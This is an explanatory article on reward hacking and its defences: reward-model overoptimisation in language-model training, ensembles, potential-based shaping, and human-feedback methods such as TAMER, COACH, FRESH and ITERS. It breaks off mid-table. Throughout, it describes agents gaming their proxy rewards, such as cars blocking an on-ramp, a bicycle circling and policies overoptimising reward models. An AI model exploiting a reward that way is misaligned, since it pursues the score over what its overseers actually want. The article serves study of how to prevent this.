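# Reward-model ensembles and learned reward shaping as defences against reward hacking

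## What goes wrong when an agent optimises a proxy for what people want?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. People write or train the reward to express what they want. When it does so imperfectly, the agent can learn to score well in ways nobody would endorse, which is called reward hacking. Two defences add learned models to the agent's objective. Learned reward shaping adds a correction, trained on human feedback, to a faulty reward. A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several learned rewards, so that exploiting flaws in one is not enough.

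*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving. A neural network set the acceleration of the others, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. The goal was short commutes, but the reward was the mean velocity of the traffic. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, then no longer had to brake for merging cars, so mean velocity rose. Mean commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

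The network's rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state, is its *policy*. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. In the highway example, the *true reward* is based on commute time (the shorter the better), and the *proxy reward*, which the agent trains on, is mean velocity. A simulator can calculate both. In most applications, the true reward exists only in people's judgement, and the agent never observes it.

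Mean velocity was a reasonable choice of proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that higher speeds go with shorter commutes when all cars follow the human-driver model. The relation breaks down once an optimiser pursues speed by any means. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the proxy and the true reward for policies in training. In most of their other test environments the correlation stayed positive, but optimising the proxy still sometimes lowered the true reward. A good fit on ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence that training on a proxy will improve the true reward.

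### Learning the reward from comparisons

People who cannot write down what they want may still be able to recognise it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system based on this idea, in which three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in its environment and trains on a predicted reward. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person marks the better clip in each pair. A second network, the *reward model*, trains on those choices and supplies the predicted reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents in simulated robotics performed nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

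The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A, summed over the steps if A is a clip, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and, if people keep choosing B, past each other. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction,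 and the comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

The method carries over to language models with little change. People compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips, and the reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number.

A reward model learned from comparisons of behaviour is still a proxy for what people want. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley over and over. The early comparisons covered only early behaviour, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy shifted towards behaviour where the missing part mattered. Fresh comparisons during training could correct the reward model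 as the policy changed.

### Two ways of optimising against a reward model

*Best-of-n* leaves the language model as it is. The system draws n responses to a prompt from an existing model, the *reference policy*, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. A larger n means harder optimisation. The usual measure of how far this moves the output is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them than the reference policy does. The standard formula for best-of-n is

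KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, selection can move it at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever n is. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the n draws hardly ever repeat one, as with long free-form answers.

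Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Because the policy could drift anywhere the reward model scores highly, the usual objective includes a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's response, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a single response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. With β = 0.1, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.23 for a response that training has made ten times more likely.

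The policy that maximises the objective gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Any error in the reward is therefore divided by β and exponentiated. If the reward model overrates one response by half a unit and β is 0.1, that response becomes e⁵, or about 148, times likelier relative to the others than it should be. A larger β reduces this factor, but it also reduces the effect of the reward model's correct judgements in the same way.

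### Overoptimisation

Measuring how much harm such errors do as optimisation continues would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), called the *gold reward model*, as the true reward. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

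The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. That last stage, with the proxy reward still climbing and the true reward on its way down, is *overoptimisation*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty). Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first and β how strongly it bends back. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, so that a policy which goes four times as far in KL as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends down more slowly. The best-of-n formula also passed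 a fair test, since the experimenters chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies reached a higher peak gold reward. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The returns on data are modest: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by about 40%.

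The 2022 experiment used a gold model in place of human judges, and it was run on OpenAI's own GPT-3 models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the pattern with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Human evaluators confirmed it in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), where they found a policy better after 79 training steps and much worse after 158, while its proxy reward kept rising.

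Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy reward is real. Under these assumptions, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and concluded that the errors of their proxies must break the assumptions in some way. Errors that grow large on unusual responses, which a policy reaches only after much optimisation, could explain the fall.

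Not every wrong proxy produces the curve. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong everywhere, but it still ranks all responses correctly and does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example and lists other shapes that theory allows, such as a true reward that falls from the start or one that falls and then recovers. A proxy's errors matter when they favour the behaviour that optimisation is moving towards.

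The KL penalty has proved a limited remedy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping the training early. The gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just halted it sooner, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies under a standard penalty and saw the gold reward level off instead of collapsing, but 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward came without a matching gain in gold reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that the penalty limits the damage a proxy can do but does not correct the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training of language models drops the penalty to let the model move further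 from its starting point.

### Could a proxy be safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This means that the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because the one room it leaves out is never worth more than a room it rewards.

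The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9, even though their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

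This standard is very demanding, and it applies regardless of which policies training is likely to reach. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a looser one, under which the proxy need only correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this definition, mean velocity is a reasonable proxy that larger networks hack. The stricter result still shows that a designer can't guarantee safety by leaving out only the less important parts of what people want.

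### Two defences

Since the proxy will be wrong somewhere, one option is to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the reward that a person wrote and add a learned *corrective term* g:

corrected reward = proxy reward + g.

The term g is a neural network trained on human comparisons of trajectories, using the same Bradley-Terry formula. On the highway, it would ideally subtract reward when a car sits still on the ramp and stay near zero elsewhere. A mostly sensible reward may need fixing in only a few places, so people could have far less to teach the agent than if it learned the whole reward from them.

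An ensemble learns its reward from comparisons instead of starting with a written one. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point, and combined their scores, for instance by taking the lowest. A response that exploits a quirk of one model then gains little, provided the others do not share the quirk.

Reward-model ensembles and learned reward shaping both add models to the objective, and those models can be wrong too. Five reward models trained on the same data may all overrate the same bad response. A learned corrective term, g, is grounded in human preferences only for the kinds of behaviour people compared. If no comparison showed a car creeping along the ramp at walking pace, nothing ties g's value there to what people want, but the policy still trains on it.

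## When does an added reward term change what the agent learns to do?

Researchers first used reward shaping to speed up learning under a reward they trusted. A soccer-playing program that earns reward only for goals gets no sign of which earlier moves helped, so it learns slowly. A *shaping term* F, added to the reward R at every step, can supply hints along the way:

shaped reward = R + F.

The hints can also change the task. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus whenever it was heading towards the goal. *Shaping*, a university lecture (Parr, 2024), describes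 a similar case in which a soccer robot receives a bonus for reaching the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal raises the reward for a forward step to 2, while a backward step still gives -1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and with no time limit it can collect more reward by repeating this than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each backward step removes this gain.

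### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this remedy general. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and let the shaping term for a move from s to s' be

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that adding a term of this form, called *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chooses. In Klassen's row, the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 pay 3 for each step forward and take 3 for each step back.

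To see why it works, add up the shaping terms along a trajectory, discounting each one as the return does. The first three come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

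In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. In a task that ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices don't affect its starting state s₀, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is equally close to optimal under the original reward.

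Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any change that is not potential-based will make a worse policy the best one in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know more about that environment to be sure. For example, a penalty on an action that the best policy never takes only lowers the returns of other policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

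### Why a correction must give up the guarantee

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping won't change which policy is best. This is useful when the reward is right, but it means such shaping can't correct a wrong reward. In the highway example, a designer might give states a higher potential the more cars have left the ramp. The agent would get extra reward each time a car merged, but over a whole episode the shaping would add the same amount to every policy's return, so blocking the ramp would be as attractive as before.

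In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) learn a reward correction from human feedback. In a gridworld from that paper, the agent either moves forward or turns 90 degrees clockwise at each step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, each forward step gives −1, and turning gives 0. Suppose the goal is four steps straight ahead and later rewards are not discounted. Walking to the goal returns 1 − 4 = −3, while turning on the spot until time runs out returns 0, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

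Now let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and zero when the episode ends. Walking raises the potential from −4 to 0, one unit per step, which adds 4 to the return and brings it to 1. Turning leaves the potential at −4 until the last step, when it jumps to zero and adds the same 4. Turning now returns 4, still 3 more than walking. Müller and Kudenko (2025) conclude more generally in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to finish at a goal rather than elsewhere must come from the original reward.

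A penalty of 0.1 per turn makes walking score higher than turning on the spot, which the potential could not do. Over a 50-step episode, turning on the spot now returns −5, and walking still returns −3. The penalty is not potential-based, because four turns bring the agent back to its starting state with 0.4 less reward, whereas undiscounted potential differences around a loop always add up to zero. Any penalty above 0.06 per turn would be enough for a 50-step episode, but a 20-step episode would need one above 0.15.

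A much larger penalty for turning can change the agent's route, because it also applies to turns that the route needs. Suppose that walls leave two routes to the goal, a short one with four forward steps and four turns and a long one with six forward steps and two turns. With a penalty of c per turn, their returns are −3 − 4c and −5 − 2c. At c = 0.1, the short route has the higher return, −3.4 against −5.2. Once c passes 1, the long route has the higher return; at c = 1.5, it returns −8 and the short route returns −9. The larger penalty still stops the agent from turning on the spot, but it also makes the agent take the long route.

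The turn charge and the bicycle bonus are mathematically the same kind of term, and both change the best policy. We can tell that the charge fixes a bad reward and that the bonus spoiled a good one only because we know what people want.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The final potential matters because the state where an episode ends depends on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the agent starts from a potential of 0. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the agent should now choose the state that gives no reward. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 100 and 0. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward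 for the last move instead, but then differences in potential between the states just before the end can cause the same problem.

A time limit also counts as an ending. If training cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps, the state the agent is in at the cutoff needs a potential of zero on that occasion. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode.

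In the gridworld, forgetting this rule would reverse the result. The turning agent's potential would stay at −4 to the end, so shaping would add nothing, and turning would return 0 while walking returned 1. The mistake would happen to fix the reward here, because keeping the final potential penalises finishing far from the goal, but in Grześ's example it makes a correct reward wrong.

### Potentials that change during training

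The potential can change during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of how good each state is as the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes learning the potential with the help of a model that interprets images and text, and updating it throughout training.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives such changes if the shaping term uses each state's potential at the time the agent reached it:

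F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times of arrival at s and s'. What the agent receives on entering a state then cancels what it pays on leaving, as before. If the designer updated the potential of s between the two moments, say from 5 to 7, and charged the new value on departure, the agent would lose 2 by passing through. Such leftovers depend on the route, so they can change which policy is best.

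Devlin and Kudenko found that agents could learn the shortest route through a maze even when the potential never settled, although many researchers had assumed that it must settle before the agent could settle on a policy. Each time the agent entered a square, the program drew a new random potential for that square. In one version, the draw was between 0 and 50. In the other, it was between 0 and the distance to the goal, which on average rewarded moving away from the goal. In both versions, the agents learned the shortest route, which takes 41 steps, within 1,000 episodes, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

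Many modern training methods store past steps and train on them repeatedly. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns that updating only the arrival potential of a stored step breaks the cancellation. Updating both potentials preserves the form, but the agent then trains on a sequence of differently shaped rewards, and the theorem does not establish that its learning will converge.

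Potentials are allowed to change over time, but converting an arbitrary bonus into such a potential can still change the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Behboudian and colleagues showed this in 2022 for a conversion method that Harutyunyan and colleagues had published in 2015. Behboudian's group proposed reducing the shaping term during training until it no longer affects the final policy. That protects a correct reward, but if the reward is faulty and the shaping term corrects it, the correction would be removed while it is still needed.

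### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem concerns the returns of policies, but an agent with limited training time may not find the best policy. Many agents estimate the return from each action in each state and choose actions by comparing these estimates. Bahrpeyma explains that, for simple agents of this kind, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for state s. A good potential therefore helps the agent learn faster, while a bad one gives it wrong estimates that training has to correct.

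Even a perfect potential can fail to help an agent learn. If Φ(s) is the highest return obtainable from s, every right action earns a shaped reward of zero and every wrong one earns less. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent whose value estimates started at 0 learned the route quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps. With initial estimates of 1, every untried action looks better than the right one, so the agent has to try them all, some several times. With initial estimates of −1, the agent can rate a mediocre action it tried early above a better one it has not tried.

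Adding the same constant to every potential except the final ones also leaves the best policy unchanged. But in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, Müller and Kudenko found that the agent solved the task reliably with only two of the constants they tried.

With several agents, shaping can have a permanent effect on the outcome. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping doesn't change a game's equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. But shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a game that Devlin and Kudenko tested, two agents could take a safe reward of 5, or try to match each other's choice for 10 at the risk of −10. They learned to match less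 than 10% of the time without shaping, and more often with random potentials.

Shaping can seem to fix a faulty reward when it has only changed how learning proceeds. In the gridworld, the potential gives an agent immediate reward for each step towards the goal, but rewards an agent that turns on the spot only at the end of the episode. Early in training, before its estimates reflect that delayed reward, the agent may well walk to the goal. Someone who stopped training then could conclude that the shaping had fixed the reward, but turning on the spot is still the best policy, and the agent may return to it with longer training.

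## How is human feedback turned into a learned shaping term?

A person watching an agent can press one key for "good" and another for "bad", and the designer of the learning program has to decide what those key presses mean. "Good" could be a reward for the agent to collect as often as possible, a judgement that the last action was right, or a sign that the agent has improved. Each interpretation leads to a different algorithm, and an agent trained under the wrong interpretation can learn behaviour the person did not intend to teach.

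### Praise as a judgement on an action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A model H(s, a) learns to predict the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

TAMER does not add up predicted signals over the future, as ordinary reinforcement learning would, because a trainer who presses "good" has already considered where the action leads. Adding them up can also cause a "positive circuits" problem in goal-based tasks, which Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, traced to people's tendency to give more praise than blame. An agent that values future praise almost as much as immediate praise can collect more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal, which ends the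 episode. In two experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained virtual animals, and their signals fitted a comment on the action better than a reward. This suggests that people don't mean their feedback as something to maximise.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and the agents cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. Knox and Stone compared them with a published reinforcement learner, which cleared about 5 lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Nineteen people trained agents for the Mountain Car task, where the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. TAMER therefore spread each feedback signal over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The four trainers without a computer science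 background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

*Deep TAMER* (2017) extends the method to video-game images by using a deep neural network as the model. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that Deep TAMER agents came to outperform their trainers. The trainers only had to recognise good play, which is easier than producing it.

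*Policy shaping* also treats feedback as a judgement on the action, but allows for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe a version called Advise, which assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, Advise gives it the probability

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one extra "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.94. The labels carry no information when C = 0.5, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are. This probability directly affects which action the agent chooses, so the agent has no extra reward to accumulate.

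### Adding the prediction to a task reward

A TAMER agent ignores any reward that the task itself provides. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to use both. They described human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the task reward as poor in information but flawless. On Mountain Car, they tested eight ways of combining a trained model H with a reinforcement learner, under the name TAMER+RL. One of the eight is a learned shaping term in its simplest form:

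combined reward = task reward + w · H(s, a).

The weight w shrank by 2% after every episode, so about 13% of it remained after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. Knox and Stone required the influence of H to fade so that the best policy under the task reward would stay the best. This also means the method cannot permanently correct a faulty reward. The method improved on reinforcement learning alone in total reward over 500 episodes and in final performance. The most effective method overall added w · H only when the agent chose an action and left the reward unchanged. Most of the successful combinations still finished ahead when the plain reinforcement learner had 1,000 episodes instead of 500.

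Knox and Stone also turned H into a potential by taking its highest value in each state, and this had the least effect of the eight methods. They suggest that people's feedback compares the actions available in a state and contains little information about which states are better. Using potential-based shaping for its guarantee may therefore discard most of what the trainer taught.

### Praise as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

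TAMER works best if a given action in a given state always receives about the same feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's feedback also depends on how the learner behaved before. The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog, whose moves were programmed in advance, to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. In the first two episodes, depending on the group, the dog walked straight across the forbidden squares, took a long detour around them or took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. On average, people praised the first step of the detour if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, the step received an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3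 if it had taken the detour all along and −10.8 if it had previously taken the shortest permitted route.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from state s onward. The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) makes an action more probable after positive feedback and less probable after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback.

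Suppose a state offers three actions with returns of 0, 5 and 10. At first the agent nearly always takes the worst one, so V is about 0. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage gives about +5 for the middle action and +10 for the best. Later, the agent takes the best action 95% of the time and the worst one 5% of the time, so V is 9.5. The best action now gets +0.5, and the middle one would get −4.5.

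An agent that treats feedback as a fixed reward for each action has stored a score of 5 for the middle action and 10 for the best one. As the trainer gives the best action new signals of +0.5, its score falls. Once the score drops below 5, the agent switches to the middle action, even though the trainer only ever praised the best one. A COACH agent keeps choosing the best action because even a small positive signal makes that action more likely.

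MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. When they rewarded it once more for staying, it moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and so lowered the predicted score for staying. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the teaching strategies COACH was built for.

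Other trainers may give different kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compared learners under several kinds of simulated feedback. TAMER did poorly when the feedback was the immediate reward for each step, because it considers only the next signal. COACH can also go wrong with such feedback, because it doesn't discount later rewards. If one route gives 4 and then 10, and another gives 10 at once, COACH chooses the first even when the discount factor γ is below 0.6, which makes the second better. Shah and colleagues corrected this in a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges under immediate-reward, right-or-wrong and advantage feedback.

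Bahrpeyma concludes from the dog experiment that an advantage represents human feedback better than a reward does. But a shaping term is part of the reward, so the agent adds it up over time. Two later methods use human feedback as a shaping term and have to deal with this accumulation.

### FRESH: a bonus for approved behaviour

*FRESH* (Feedback-based REward SHaping; Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses two Atari video games, Bowling and Skiing, in which useful reward arrives late. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins in one turn arrive only at the end of the next turn. In Skiing, the agent learns how many gates it passed only when the game ends.

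The process begins with 100 games of random play. A person watches recordings, starting with the highest-scoring game, and labels actions and states as good or bad. The person can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. Xiao and colleagues collected 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing before training began. They then asked for more labels every 30 games and retrained the feedback network after every 300 new labels.

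The network has shared lower layers and 20 small output networks, called heads. Ten heads predict which action is best, and ten predict whether a state is good. Each head starts with different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the labels (bootstrapping), so the heads should agree where the labels determine the prediction and differ elsewhere. A "good" label raises the predicted probability that the labelled action is best, and a "bad" label raises the combined probability of the other actions.

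The system averages the heads' outputs to get a prediction, and computes a confidence value from their spread:

confidence = 1 − standard deviation across the heads.

The agent earns an action bonus r_a of 1 if it takes the predicted best action and the confidence is high enough, and otherwise 0. It earns a state bonus r_s of 1 if it reaches a state that the heads confidently predict to be good. The total is

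shaped reward = game reward + 0.2 · r_a + 0.1 · r_s.

The strict confidence threshold for states, 0.98, let through about 85% of the predictions, while the threshold for actions, 0, let through about 97%. The action formula takes the standard deviation of the actions' index numbers, which are arbitrary, so the same level of disagreement among the heads can produce different results. If ten heads split evenly between actions 1 and 2, the deviation is 0.53 and the prediction passes, but if they split evenly between actions 1 and 4, the deviation is 1.58 and the prediction fails.

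Over five runs, each with new human feedback, FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert. The best standard reinforcement learner scored 70.5. In Skiing, FRESH averaged −4,400, the same as the expert. Deep TAMER had already averaged about 180 in Bowling without using the game's score at all, so most of the gain in that game may come from the feedback rather than from combining it with the reward. Skiing gives better evidence that combining them helps, since FRESH outperformed a policy that took the feedback network's preferred actions.

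Xiao and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered in Bowling. With one head of each kind instead of ten, the average score fell below the human expert's and varied more between runs. Twenty of each kind did worse than ten, perhaps because more heads are harder to train. Labels on actions alone worked nearly as well as labels on both actions and states, but labels on states alone were not enough. This fits Knox and Stone's suggestion that people's feedback is mainly about actions.

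The bonus brought back the problem of positive circuits, because early in training agents could collect it by repeatedly going over the same states. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for steps on which the screen barely changed, which worked in these two games but would not stop a longer loop. They note that a potential-based version of the bonus would remove the problem, but leave that version to future work.

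FRESH assumes that the task reward is accurate but sparse, so the feedback only has to help the agent find behaviour that the game already rewards. The two weights stay constant, so the bonus could in principle outweigh the game's score. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the bonus can correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

### ITERS: a penalty for behaviour that people reject

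Gajcin and colleagues designed ITERS (Iterative Reward Shaping) for that case. It starts from a reward that may be wrong and repeats a cycle of training and correction.

The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps. The system then shows the user the ten trajectories that score highest under the current reward, because exploitation of a faulty reward is most likely to appear there. The user marks where any bad stretch starts and ends, and can explain what is wrong with it by pointing to a feature of the state, such as the car's speed, by pointing to the actions, or by writing a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".

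The program uses the user's explanation to turn one mark into 10,000 training examples, keeping the part that the user called important and randomising everything else. If the complaint is about four turns in a row, it generates thousands of stretches with the same four turns in different positions. A neural network then learns to predict how many times the user has marked a stretch. Its training data also include the behaviour of an agent fully trained on the faulty reward, with a starting count of zero. When a new mark matches a stored example in the important respects, the program raises that example's count by one.

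In the next round of training, the network's output for the last few steps becomes part of the reward. Gajcin and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign, as the environment's reward plus λ times the network's output. Since the output is a predicted number of complaints, a positive λ would then pay the agent for behaviour the user had rejected. Their text describes a penalty that grows with the number of marks, so the intended formula is

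corrected reward = environment's reward − λ · predicted number of marks.

The penalty grows with the count of marks, so it can adjust to the size of the fault. In the gridworld from the previous section, with λ = 0.1, one mark on a stretch of turning subtracts about 0.1 per step, or 5 over a 50-step episode. If the goal is eight steps away, walking there gives a return of 1 − 8 = −7, so turning on the spot is still better. A second mark doubles the penalty for turning to 10, which makes walking better.

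Because the network scores a whole stretch of moves, it can penalise four turns in a row without penalising the single turns that a route requires. This penalty is harder for the agent to learn from, because the agent observes its position and orientation but not its recent moves. The same turn in the same place can therefore be penalised on one occasion and not on another.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the method in three environments. Each of the starting rewards left something out:

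| Environment | Missing from the reward | Behaviour marked | Best λ | Average number of marked trajectories |
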